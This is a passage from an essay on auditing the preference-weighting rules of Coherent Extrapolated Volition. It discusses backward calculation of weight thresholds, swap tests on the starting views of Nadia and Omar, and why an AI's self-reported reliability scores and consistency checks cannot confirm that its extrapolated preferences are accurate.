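The audit requires data on what people want and how they score. For CEV, both come from extrapolation, and nobody can observe either. Present-day scores are a poor substitute. A rule that fails on them could be harmless if extrapolation removes the differences between people, and a rule that passes could still favour capable people if extrapolation adds differences through distance or spread.

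An auditor can work backwards instead. Suppose 70% of the eighty would want Y after extrapolation. X then wins only if each of the twenty has at least 1.6 times the weight of one of the eighty. If the twenty score 0.9, the eighty would have to score about 0.56 or less if weights equal scores, or about 0.71 or less if the rule squares them. The auditor can then say how large a gap in scores would change the outcome, but not whether that gap will exist. The 70% is also an assumption, so the calculation has to cover a range of possible splits among the eighty.

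It also matters when the auditor makes the swap. Swapping the final preferences tests only the rule that combines them. Nadia and Omar, who talked until they agreed, would pass that test because they now want the same thing. To detect Nadia's influence on Omar, the auditor would have to swap their starting views and rerun the whole extrapolation. But Omar might develop differently if he started from Nadia's view, and his spread, muddle and distance might all change. The swap test requires everything else to stay fixed.

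The same AI would supply the extrapolated preferences and the scores, so a mistake in its model of a person could affect both. *E³mo-Bench* describes its reliability figures as the model's own estimates, not an independent measure of accuracy. The same would be true of an AI's estimate of how muddled Fred would be after fifty years of learning. A second AI could check the first, but it might make the same mistakes if the two had learned from similar data.

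Consistency checks also can't show that these predictions are correct. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who consistently applies an unusual interpretation of "helpful" can pass every consistency test while measuring something else. An AI could likewise give the same wrong account of Fred's extrapolated preference every time. They add that no diagnostic can recover a preference that doesn't exist. If full knowledge would leave Fred with no view on some question, a high score for the view the AI attributes to him would give weight to a preference he wouldn't have.
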